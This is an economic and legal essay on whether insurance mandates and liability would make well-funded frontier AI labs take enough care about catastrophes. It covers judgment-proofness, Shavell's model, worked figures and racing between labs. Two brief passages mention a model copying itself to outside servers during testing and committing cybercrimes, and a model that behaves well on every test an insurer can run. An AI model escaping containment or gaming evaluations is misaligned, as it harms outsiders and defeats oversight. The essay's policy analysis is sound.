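# Do AI labs that already invest heavily in safety need catastrophe insurance to make them careful enough?

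## The disagreement, and how liability and insurance work

Under proposals for AI catastrophe insurance, the companies that train the most capable general AI models would carry cover against rare, very large losses that their systems cause. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers or, more loosely, labs. A catastrophe can be anything from an incident costing a few hundred million dollars to one that kills millions of people. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives as reference points the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

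Insurance mainly spreads losses and gets victims paid. Its supporters in AI policy also expect that a lab that has to buy insurance will become more careful. But the large labs already spend money on safety, so the dispute is over what insurance would add to their existing reasons to be careful.

### The two positions

On one view, insurance would add very little. A lab whose model did a billion dollars of damage would already face lawsuits, lost customers and hostile lawmakers. Evidence from outside AI lends this some support. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites studies in which the reputational harm from a lawsuit deterred companies more effectively than the money they stood to lose. In the worst cases the lab's leaders would die along with everyone else, and an insurance bill would add nothing to their motive to prevent that. It is also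 unclear what an insurer could teach a lab. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring an AI insurance start-up and talked to 15 people in the insurance industry, ruled out frontier labs as customers. They concluded that companies of that size mostly do not need outside insurance and know far more about the risk than an insurer does. Some who hold this view add that compulsory insurance is a roundabout form of licensing, and that a government worried about extreme risks should simply license the labs.

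Those who disagree accept nearly all of this but don't think it settles the question, because a lab weighs its own losses, and in a catastrophe most of the losses fall on other people. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, builds on a remark by the policy writer Dean Ball to calculate how much less a lab gains than society does from preventing a catastrophe. In the example, a lab is worth $800 billion and a cyberattack with its model does $5 trillion of damage. Baker assumes that the company is finished once it owes about $400 billion, so any claim above this makes no difference to it. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $40 million to the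 company and $500 million to society. Baker concludes that the company's incentive is large but smaller than it should be. This is more plausible than Ball's conclusion that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such events, since a company will pay a good deal to avoid losing everything it has.

### What liability does, and where it stops

Economists call the part of a loss that falls on others an external cost. Exhaust fumes are the everyday example: the driver gets the trip, and people along the road breathe the fumes. External costs can easily exceed the worth of the company behind them. BFI's *Carbon Burden* (2024), a research brief from the University of Chicago, estimates that for 77% of the US companies studied, the future social cost of their carbon emissions is greater than their entire market value. (Carbon does its damage gradually, of course, where an AI catastrophe would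 come all at once.)

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, is the oldest way to make those who cause such costs pay them. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, gives the example of driving. If drivers must pay for the injuries they cause, they have a reason to put the phone away, slow down, and skip unnecessary trips. Lawsuits work less well for exhaust fumes, because the harm is spread across many victims and is too small for each to be worth suing over, so Weil would tax the fumes instead.

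Who pays for harm depends on which of two rules applies. Under negligence, a driver pays if he failed to take reasonable care, for instance by texting. Under strict liability, a company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful it was. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

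Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to dynamite. He argues that a negligence claim depends on identifying a missing precaution, but sometimes no known precaution would have worked, and the mistake was releasing the model at all. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find the release itself negligent, and that strict liability would discourage useful products whose benefits go largely to people other than the lab. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different harms.

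Both rules deter less when the person who caused the harm can't pay for all of it. Suppose a driver with $5,000 in savings and no insurance injures a pedestrian, and the court awards $400,000. The driver pays only $5,000, so a possible $400,000 award gives him no more financial reason to drive carefully than a $5,000 one. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) applies the idea to frontier labs, arguing that each company's ability to pay caps its liability in practice, so past that point a lab has no financial reason to add more precautions and victims bear the remaining losses.

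The choice between strict liability and negligence still matters a little when damages could exceed a lab's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a lab with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The more profitable release carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster bankrupts the lab, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the cautious release gives the lab a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, and therefore of surviving. The size of this advantage depends on how well juries can judge an AI lab's safety practices, and Ramakrishnan grants that the problem of damages exceeding a lab's assets remains severe under negligence too.

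Liability can also discourage caution. A lab that investigates the dangers of its own models creates evidence that it knew about them, which a plaintiff can use to seek punitive damages, a penalty on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for AI because outsiders depend on the labs to discover the risks. A company that already expects a ruinous judgment may also take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it.

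### What an insurer changes

A self-employed plumber might pay $1,500 a year for liability insurance with a $1,000 deductible and a $500,000 policy limit. If he floods the flat downstairs and does $40,000 of damage, he pays the $1,000 deductible and the insurer pays the other $39,000. If he burns down the building and does $2 million of damage, the insurer pays only up to the $500,000 limit. He owes the remaining $1.5 million, which he almost certainly does not have.

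He may also get a little careless about checking joints, now that a flood costs him only $1,000. This is moral hazard, and every insurer expects it. The standard remedies go some way beyond the deductible:

- An insurer can charge less to a customer who is safer, as with a discount for a house with sprinklers. A premium that moves with the customer's risk in this way is a risk-priced premium.
- It can inspect. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) mentions boilers, buildings and cars as fields where insurers tie cover to inspections and safety standards.
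- It can write conditions into the policy and reject claims from customers who broke them. Many cyber insurers insist on multi-factor authentication, for example.
- It can refuse to insure. In most US states nobody may legally drive without liability cover, so a driver whom every insurer turns away has to stay off the road. Refusal would restrain a lab only if the law, or the lab's customers, demanded cover.

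Insurers sometimes pay for research as well. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours' houses but gains nothing from that, whereas a company that insures the whole street saves money on every house. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment. US insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical goods, and in 1959 they set up an institute that went on to rate cars for crashworthiness and lobby for airbags. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Insurers deserve some of the credit, though better roads and federal safety rules surely helped. The three writers all have ties to a company that sells services for insuring AI.

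These effects are not automatic. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point to cyber insurance. Insurers there often base premiums on a customer's revenue or industry because they cannot measure its security, so a customer who spends more on security pays the same premium. After a breach, some insurers also supply lawyers who keep the findings out of written reports so that nobody can use them in court. This lowers the customer's legal risk, but the customer also learns less about what went wrong. Trout, who is far more hopeful about insurance, concedes this point and wants transparency laws to address it.

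In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for the reduction in harm that remains after subtracting the effect of moral hazard. (Trout works for one of the new AI insurance companies, but the research predates the job.) Insurance can have this effect only where something already distorts the customer's incentives. So if the first position is right, and large labs already take as much care as society would want, an insurer has nothing to correct, and moral hazard can only make things worse.

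Being judgment-proof is one such distortion. A lab that could never pay a $5 trillion judgment could still pay an annual premium that reflects the chance of causing one. If the premium falls when the lab becomes safer, the lab pays part of the external cost before anything has gone wrong. No lab would buy such cover voluntarily, since it would be paying to insure debts it could escape through bankruptcy. This is why there are proposals for an insurance mandate, a law that requires a company to carry a stated amount of cover. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California working group that insurance without liability will not make companies bear their costs, because a company has nothing to insure if it doesn't owe its victims anything.

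### Where the two sides talk past each other

Much of the argument for the first position concerns a lab's total incentive, which is everything it stands to lose. The second position concerns the marginal incentive, which is what the lab gains from one more unit of safety effort. Either can be high while the other is low. A homeowner who could lose everything in a fire will buy a smoke alarm but may not pay for a brick wall that mostly protects the house next door. In one version of Baker's model, where each further dollar of safety spending achieves less than the last, the company would willingly spend $13.3 million on preventing the attack, which might well seem careful on its own, but the full social cost would justify $35.2 million.

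The judgment-proof gap opens only when damages exceed what a lab could pay. If a model causes $500 million of damage and the victims can prove their case, a lab worth hundreds of billions pays in full, so liability gives it a reason to be careful even without an insurer. Insurance for such losses mostly evens out the company's costs over time. A start-up with $20 million in the bank would reach its limit much sooner, so evidence that compulsory insurance made small companies safer does not necessarily apply to the largest labs. A mandate for, say, $1 billion of cover would also leave the gap unchanged at a lab that could pay $1 billion itself, though the insurer's inspections might have other benefits.

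Compensating victims is a separate issue from preventing accidents. A policy whose premium doesn't depend on how careful a lab is could pay every victim promptly without preventing any accidents. There is therefore a decent argument for compulsory insurance to compensate victims, whichever side is right about incentives.

### Which catastrophes these tools can reach

Liability and insurance work best for accidents. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt strangers. Companies already have some market incentive to prevent the first kind, because customers can leave or pay less for a product they distrust, but strangers have no such leverage. Trout's example of the second kind is a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. In such a case, the fear of losing customers is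 a weaker protection than the first position tends to assume, although a scandal of that size would frighten customers too.

Liability and insurance are harder to apply to deliberate misuse than to accidents. An attacker cannot insure his own attack, so Trout limits the regulatory role of insurance to accidents, writing that "Insurers will never replace the police." But a lab whose carelessness made an attack possible could owe damages, and in principle it could insure against that liability. Ramakrishnan thinks a lab could be liable for negligence if it failed to protect a model from theft or released a highly dangerous one without due care, but should not be liable merely because its model taught programming to a novice who later robbed a crypto wallet. It is uncertain where courts would draw the line between these cases. Proving a claim would also be difficult because, as Schwarcz and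 Wolff note, the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI.

Some events would cause more damage than anyone could pay for. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil considers a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so a death toll of two million would cost it nothing more. Weil would use punitive damages to make companies pay for such risks. If an AI system killed most of humanity, no court or insurer would be left to award or pay damages. Insurance could still help indirectly, if the precautions that an insurer demands against a $10 billion accident also make extinction less likely. AI Frontiers predicts that they will. That seems plausible for some precautions, such as securing a model against theft, but it is much less certain that precautions would help against a model that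 behaves well in every test an insurer knows how to run.

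## What economic theory predicts for a company with much to lose

The claim that a lab takes too little care because it could never pay for a whole catastrophe comes from a simple model of accidents that the economist Steven Shavell set out in the 1980s. The model is precise enough to show how much a given insurance policy would change the lab's level of care.

### Shavell's model

A company decides how much to spend on safety each year. Call the amount x. The chance of a disaster that year is p(x), which falls as x rises. The disaster does harm H, and the company is worth W. If courts make the company pay for whatever harm it causes, its expected yearly cost is

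x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and W)

because it cannot lose more than it has. Society bears the whole harm, so the cost it would want to minimise is

x + p(x) × H

When H is smaller than W, the two expressions are identical, and a company looking after its own money takes the right amount of care. When H is larger, the company stops too early. It keeps adding precautions as long as another dollar of spending lowers its expected loss by at least a dollar. The cheap and effective precautions come first, so each further dollar buys a smaller drop in the risk, and a company that counts only W reaches its stopping point sooner than one that counted all of H. (In calculus terms, the company stops where −p′(x) = 1/W, and society would want it to go on until −p′(x) = 1/H.)

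A modest shortfall in safety spending can leave the risk of catastrophe much higher. In Baker's model of the $5 trillion cyberattack, the figures imply that roughly every $6 million of spending halves the remaining risk. The company would spend $13.3 million, which leaves a yearly chance of about 1 in 46,000. Society would want it to spend $35.2 million, which is less than three times as much but would make the attack more than twelve times less likely, at about 1 in 575,000.

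The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out a complication in 1990. A bankrupt company hands over whatever it has left, which doesn't include money it has already spent on safety. So a dollar of safety spending costs the owners a full dollar only if no disaster happens. If the chance of ruin is 30%, the dollar costs them 70 cents on average, and such a company might even take too much care. But at a 0.1% chance of ruin, the discount is a tenth of a cent. Shavell therefore thought the effect mattered less for rare harms, and Trout agrees that it would do nothing to offset the problem for catastrophes.

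### A worked example

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 0.10% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. A safety programme that costs $1.5 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.05%. (These are round numbers for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones.)

The programme prevents 0.05% of society's $5 trillion in expected harm, or $2.5 billion a year, so it is well worth its $1.5 billion price. But the lab itself stands to lose $1 trillion, and preventing 0.05% of that saves it $500 million. The lab cares enough about safety to pay $400 million for the programme, but it won't pay $1.5 billion.

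Now suppose the law requires the lab to carry $20 billion of insurance, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide to one company, and that the insurer measures the risk perfectly and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then $20 million a year without the programme and $10 million with it. That saving is the only incentive the policy adds, and it raises the programme's value to the lab from $500 million to $510 million, about a third of what the programme costs. Insurance would change the lab's decision only if the programme cost between $500 million and $510 million.

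For the $1.5 billion programme to pay for itself, the lab would need $3 trillion at stake, so it would need about $2 trillion of insurance cover on top of its own worth. Adopting the programme would then cut its premium from $2 billion to $1 billion, and that saving would cover the rest of the programme's cost. This much cover would be enough for this particular programme, but the lab would need $4 trillion of cover to value every precaution as highly as society does.

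Whatever the probability of a $5 trillion disaster, a lab worth $1 trillion has 20% of society's financial incentive to prevent it, and a $20 billion insurance policy raises this to 20.4%. The lab's share would be about 6% for a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic was to the United States, and 100%, even without insurance, for one as costly as the $10 billion NotPetya cyberattack.

All of this assumes strict liability. Under negligence, running the programme might clear the lab of blame, while skipping it would expose the lab to the full 0.10% chance of ruin. The programme would then be worth $1 billion a year to the lab, twice as much as before. That is still less than the programme costs, and the estimate assumes that a blameless lab would keep its customers after a $5 trillion disaster.

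### Ball's argument and the size of a disaster

In a passage Baker quotes, Dean Ball says companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes "if doing so entails real costs in the present day." With that condition, the remark is closer to a claim about the marginal incentive and fits the lab that turns down the $1.5 billion programme. But "little incentive" is still an overstatement, because the same lab would accept a $400 million programme.

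Baker's estimate of the company's incentive is probably too low, because it is based on a loss of only $400 billion when an $800 billion company fails. The owners would lose the full $800 billion, so prevention is worth $80 million to them. That is twice Baker's figure but still far less than prevention is worth to society.

Ball is right about measures that contain a very large disaster rather than prevent it. The lab has no financial incentive to take them, and a $20 billion insurance policy doesn't supply one. Suppose an emergency system can't prevent a cyberattack but would limit the damage to $2 trillion instead of $5 trillion. If the yearly chance of such an attack is 0.10%, the system is worth $3 billion a year to society. It is worth nothing to a lab with $1 trillion to lose, which goes bankrupt either way. The insurer has no reason to offer a discount for the system either, because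 it pays its full $20 billion in both cases.

### The same policy against a smaller accident

Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage and again has a yearly chance of 0.10%, which a precaution would halve. The lab can pay for all the damage, so the precaution is worth $25 million a year both to the lab and to society. If it costs $20 million, the lab buys it.

Insurance cannot improve on this. Suppose the lab buys a policy that covers the first $20 billion of losses, with a premium that always matches the expected payout. Halving the risk saves the lab $10 million in premiums and $15 million in expected losses on the $30 billion it would still have to pay itself, the same $25 million total as before. But if the insurer charges a flat premium, the lab saves only the $15 million, so it drops the $20 million precaution.

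| Arrangement | Yearly value to the lab of halving the risk of a $5 trillion disaster | Yearly value to the lab of halving the risk of a $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $500 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion policy, perfect pricing | $510 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion policy, flat premium | $500 million | $15 million |
| $2 trillion of cover above the lab's own worth, perfect pricing | $1.5 billion | $25 million |
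| For comparison: value to society | $2.5 billion | $25 million |

If the two events are equally likely, the $20 billion policy can add at most $10 million to the lab's incentive to halve the risk of the giant disaster, and can remove at most $10 million of its incentive to halve the risk of the $50 billion accident. Smaller accidents are presumably more common, though. If the $50 billion accident had a 1% chance each year, a flat premium would remove $100 million of the lab's incentive to halve that risk, ten times what perfect pricing could add for the giant disaster.

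Insurance could avoid most of this by paying only after a company has used up its own assets, as Weil proposes. Trout describes this design as a way to keep moral hazard low. The policy would then pay nothing for the $50 billion accident, and the lab would still pay for it in full. The $10 million gain against the larger disaster would remain, if the insurer could price it.

### What the labs are worth and what they could pay

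The $1 trillion lab is no longer hypothetical. For mid-2025, Trout gives valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic, which had annualised revenue of about $2 billion, and $300 billion for OpenAI. At $60 billion, halving the risk of the $5 trillion disaster would have been worth $30 million a year to Anthropic's owners. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). At that valuation, the same precaution is worth about $480 million a year. Anthropic's IPO in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), which raises the precaution's value to $750 million a year.

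OpenAI has grown too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives its latest target for a private valuation as $1.25 trillion, after a reduction. So the financial incentive of the leading labs has multiplied within eighteen months without any change in the law, which is a point for those who think insurance would add little. (More capable models may also be able to do more damage, so H could have grown as well.)

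A company worth $1.5 trillion may not have $1.5 trillion available to pay out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, describes Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document that a company publishes before selling shares. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and made a net loss of $80.7 billion. At first sight, these figures suggest that it could hardly pay anyone.

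But $72.4 billion of that loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the right to exchange, and accountants record that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Most of the reported loss therefore came from investors becoming more optimistic about Anthropic's prospects. The loss from running the business was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

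An updated filing extends the accounts to the end of September. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year. The net loss was $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from the same kind of accounting charges. Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments before the share sale, so it could pay for the $50 billion accident from cash alone.

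Much of this money is already committed, however. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracts for computing power and other purchases at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would be creditors alongside the victims. OpenAI seems to depend more on its investors' willingness to keep funding it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron first made these figures public.

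The model uses a single number, W, for both what the owners lose and what the victims can collect, but these amounts can differ. The value of a lab lies mostly in its software, reputation and staff. Trout points out that such assets sell for little in a bankruptcy, and that Californian law leaves the staff free to leave. If a $300 billion disaster also frightened away customers and investors, so that a lab worth $1.5 trillion collapsed, the victims might recover only a fraction of their losses even though the owners lost five times the damage.

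In that middle range, a lab could have more financial reason to be careful than society's losses alone would justify, even though it couldn't compensate everyone it harmed. Insurance that rescued the lab from bankruptcy would weaken this motive. Trout makes the related point that if a company's wish to survive turns out to outweigh the other distortions, the decision whether to shield it from financial distress should come first.

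### The dispute over judgment-proofness

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gave the labs' inability to pay damages as the first reason for making them insure. Weil's work on AI liability also treats it as the industry's main distortion. A year later, Trout examined whether each company could survive a $20 billion liability, and concluded that insurance has more to offer on other problems than on this one. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a liability of that size would not come close to ruining them. Many of the start-ups were less able to survive it, though Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might manage by raising more money, if the liability did not scare off their investors. The result surprised Trout, who acknowledges that it conflicts with both the 2024 paper and Weil.

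Anthropic has since moved firmly into the group that could pay, which strengthens the finding. But the finding depends on testing whether companies could pay $20 billion. Trout chose that amount because it is roughly the most insurers could cover, so the test measures how much of the problem commercial insurance can fix, not whether the largest companies would pay for the harm they might cause. If damages reached $5 trillion, none of them could pay in full, so all of them are judgment-proof to some degree.

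Trout and Weil agree more than they seem to. Weil is right that a large part of the external cost goes unpaid in the worst disasters, and Trout is right that a $20 billion policy would cover very little of it. Neither relies on private insurance for these losses. Weil proposes punitive damages, and Trout proposes that the government charge risky labs a premium, which would in effect be a tax. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the gap between a $20 billion policy and the possible losses supports this warning.

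An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, contradicts Trout's later view by naming judgment-proofness as one of three main causes of underinvestment in safety, alongside the race between labs and slow regulation. It proposes that labs jointly pay for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them can afford. Unlike a $20 billion policy, this would at least raise sums on the scale of the shortfall.

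The older argument holds up well for small labs. Trout valued the French company Mistral at about $6 billion in mid-2025. If such a company could cause $20 billion of damage, its own assets would give it 30% of society's incentive to prevent it. A well-priced policy for the remaining $14 billion would raise that share to 100%, whereas the same type of policy moves a trillion-dollar lab only from 20% to 20.4%.

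Trout also argues from a thought experiment. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and he infers that much more is going on than judgment-proofness. This inference is weak because Shavell's model, with the company's full value as W, also predicts little change. Owners who could already lose a company worth $300 billion don't have more to lose when some of that value is held in cash. The thought experiment is good evidence against measuring a lab's incentive by its cash, but it isn't evidence about whether the lab would act differently with $5 trillion at stake.

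### What the model leaves out

Trout's more general complaint is that the model counts only the money a company has now, leaving out future profits and everything people value besides money.

Future profits are the easier part to account for, because using a lab's market value for W already includes the market's estimate of them. The founders may expect more than the market does. If they believed that their $1 trillion lab would be worth $3 trillion, they would buy the $1.5 billion programme even without an insurer. Market values also change a lot. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading before the price fell, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Trout warned in 2025 that the AI boom might turn to bust, possibly because of an AI disaster. If it did, a lab's incentive to be careful would shrink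 with its share price.

The more a lab expects to earn, the more some precautions cost it. For a lab, x includes the cost of delay as well as salaries and computers. If postponing a release cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, it would lose $1.7 billion, more than the cost of the whole programme in the example. The cost of a delay depends largely on what competitors do in the meantime.

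Managers also want to stay alive, which is a strong reason to be careful overall. But like the money they could lose, their own survival can be too weak an incentive to take each additional precaution, because it leaves out the harm to everyone else. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, which is less than one in a million of the world's population. A manager who weighs only their own death against the profits and possible medical breakthroughs could accept a risk that the other eight billion people would refuse.

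Some evidence suggests that fear of death is not enough to stop a lab. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers the risk from current models low. His colleague Samuel Marks says commercial pressure is one reason developers continue despite such risks. They may also believe that stopping alone would save nobody. Besides, fear of death gives managers a reason to be careful only about disasters that threaten their own lives, and a $5 trillion cyberattack would leave nearly all of them alive.

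A strong enough sense of mission could close the gap. In the model, the $1 trillion lab would buy the $1.5 billion programme if it counted each dollar of the $4 trillion in harm it could never pay for as at least 50 cents of its own money. The $20 billion insurance policy has the same effect as increasing the weight the lab gives each dollar of that harm by half a cent.

Anthropic has at least written concern for people outside the company into its structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. We can't infer from these provisions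 whether Anthropic, in an actual decision, would weigh a dollar of a stranger's losses as 50 cents of its own or as five. But differences in mission between labs, or in one lab over time, could easily affect how careful a lab is more than a $20 billion insurance policy would.

The last objection is that, beyond some point, having more to lose may not make a lab more careful. Trout (2024) proposes a legal cap on liability and suggests that setting it far above about $200 billion would probably lead labs to scale back their activity rather than take more care. If this is right, most of the gap in the worked example is harmless, because a lab with $1 trillion at stake is already as careful as financial incentives can make it.

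Trout asserts this without deriving it, and in Shavell's model it holds only if the useful precautions run out, which they don't on Baker's curve. A company with $200 billion at stake would spend about $7 million, while one with $5 trillion at stake would spend $35 million and end up with a twenty-fifth of the risk. Baker's curve is an assumption, and real safety research may well run short of good researchers or ideas before it runs short of money. But even then a lab could reduce the risk by doing less, for example by holding back a dangerous model. Economists count that as a lower level of activity rather than greater care, but the distinction makes no difference to the potential victims.

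The $200 billion figure is also out of date. In the same paper, Trout wants the cap to be well above what a company could pay, so that it never lowers anyone's real liability. A $200 billion cap may have met that condition for an AI start-up in 2024. For a lab worth $1 trillion, it would reduce the most the lab could lose in court by four-fifths, and halving the risk of the $5 trillion disaster would be worth $100 million to the lab instead of $500 million.

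## Why careful labs may still do too little when they compete

Shavell's model includes only one company, but real labs have rivals, and competition can make a lab too careless even about accidents it could easily pay for. Trout concluded that insurance can help more with problems like this than with judgment-proofness.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Competition already gives a lab some reason to protect its customers, who can leave if its product harms them. In the simplest economic models, a buyer who expects a product to cause $50 of harm a year pays $50 less for it, so the seller bears the cost of the harm without any lawsuit. Trout notes that companies with near-identical products may even spend too much on safety, because each improvement wins customers from competitors.

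This works less well when customers can't see the danger. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot gets facts wrong, but a bank that builds a model into hundreds of internal processes can't easily foresee what will fail. A certificate or warranty backed by an insurer's money can help. Several companies, including Trout's employer, already sell such cover for small and medium-sized losses.

Customers gain nothing by paying extra for a model that is less likely to black out a distant city, so the product's price gives labs no incentive to protect outsiders. Trout therefore expects insurers to matter most for rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, and little for everyday harm to customers.

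### The race for market share

Suppose a month of extra testing before a release would prevent $200 million of expected harm to outsiders, and the lab would have to pay for all of that harm. The delay would cost users $100 million, because they would get the new model a month later, so it would still benefit society. But the lab expects to lose $2 billion of business to a rival in that month, so it releases the model without the extra testing. Most of the $2 billion is no loss to society, since the rival gains what the lab loses.

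Perfectly priced insurance would leave this decision unchanged. By waiting, the lab would save $200 million in premiums rather than $200 million in expected damages, and it would still lose the $2 billion. Trout accepts that insurers would have no effect on the race if they could influence labs only through fair premiums.

Lost business is also much easier to see than a prevented accident. Customers leave within weeks, while managers may have left long before a rare disaster happens. For a start-up, falling behind can mean losing its investors. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that fears commercial failure more than lawsuits takes even less care than you would expect from its lack of assets alone.

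Formal models of an AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams skimp on safety to finish first. The danger grows when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another and, surprisingly, when they know more about one another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a simpler two-player model that also shows what liability would change.

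Each player can launch a very powerful system. Launching first brings a prize worth V and costs I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a loss D, whichever of them launched it. When the winner takes the whole prize, the player who launches first can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the player who comes second can expect

−(1 − π)D

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels D and leaves πV − I, the advantage of launching first. Each player therefore does better by launching first whenever πV is larger than I, no matter how terrible the disaster.

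Suppose the prize is $300 billion, launching costs $100 billion, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. (The numbers are for illustration, and D includes everything the owners care about, so it can exceed the value of the company.)

| Outcome for one lab | Disaster costs each lab $1 trillion | Disaster costs each lab $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| It launches first | −$60 billion | −$860 billion |
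| Its rival launches first | −$200 billion | −$1,000 billion |
| Advantage of launching first | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| Nobody launches | $0 | $0 |

Both labs would prefer that nobody launched, but each launches because it expects the other to. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region".

Liability can change this pattern because it falls only on the lab that launched. A $20 billion liability, or a perfectly priced policy against it, would cost the first lab an expected $4 billion (20% of $20 billion), reducing its advantage from $140 billion to $136 billion. The liability would have to reach $700 billion to remove the advantage. Tan's target is higher, at twice D, so that a launch happens only when it benefits the two players together. Liability for harm to everyone else would be added to that.

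The cancellation depends heavily on assuming that the rival will certainly launch. If there is an even chance that the rival would also wait, the expected loss from waiting is half as large. Launching first is then still better by $40 billion if a disaster costs each lab $1 trillion, but waiting is better by $360 billion if it costs each lab $5 trillion.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the more capable company gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pausing can be stable. So labs that fear a catastrophe enough may restrain themselves without an insurer. The companies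 in this model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh add that counting any of the public's losses would make restraint easier. A modest premium could presumably be enough to restrain labs that were already close to slowing down.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that adding companies shifts the industry's resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number, companies race even though they expect winning to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hit them even if they stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

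Elon Musk has described his own decision in much the same way. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), the Lawfare proposal for joint liability, quotes him saying he held back on AI and robots until he realised they were coming regardless: "you can either be a spectator or a participant." This belief is also convenient for someone who wants to build AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development and the heads of rival labs soon supported him, which is better evidence that the labs feel trapped.

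*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, had people play a two-player race with an uncertain finish and linked unsafe choices to falling behind. Players in a laboratory game have far less at stake than lab managers, though. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that the neglect mainly concerns catastrophes. The survey is suggestive, but it only measures researchers' opinions.

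*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it assumes that racing labs take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they use to make models more capable would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%.

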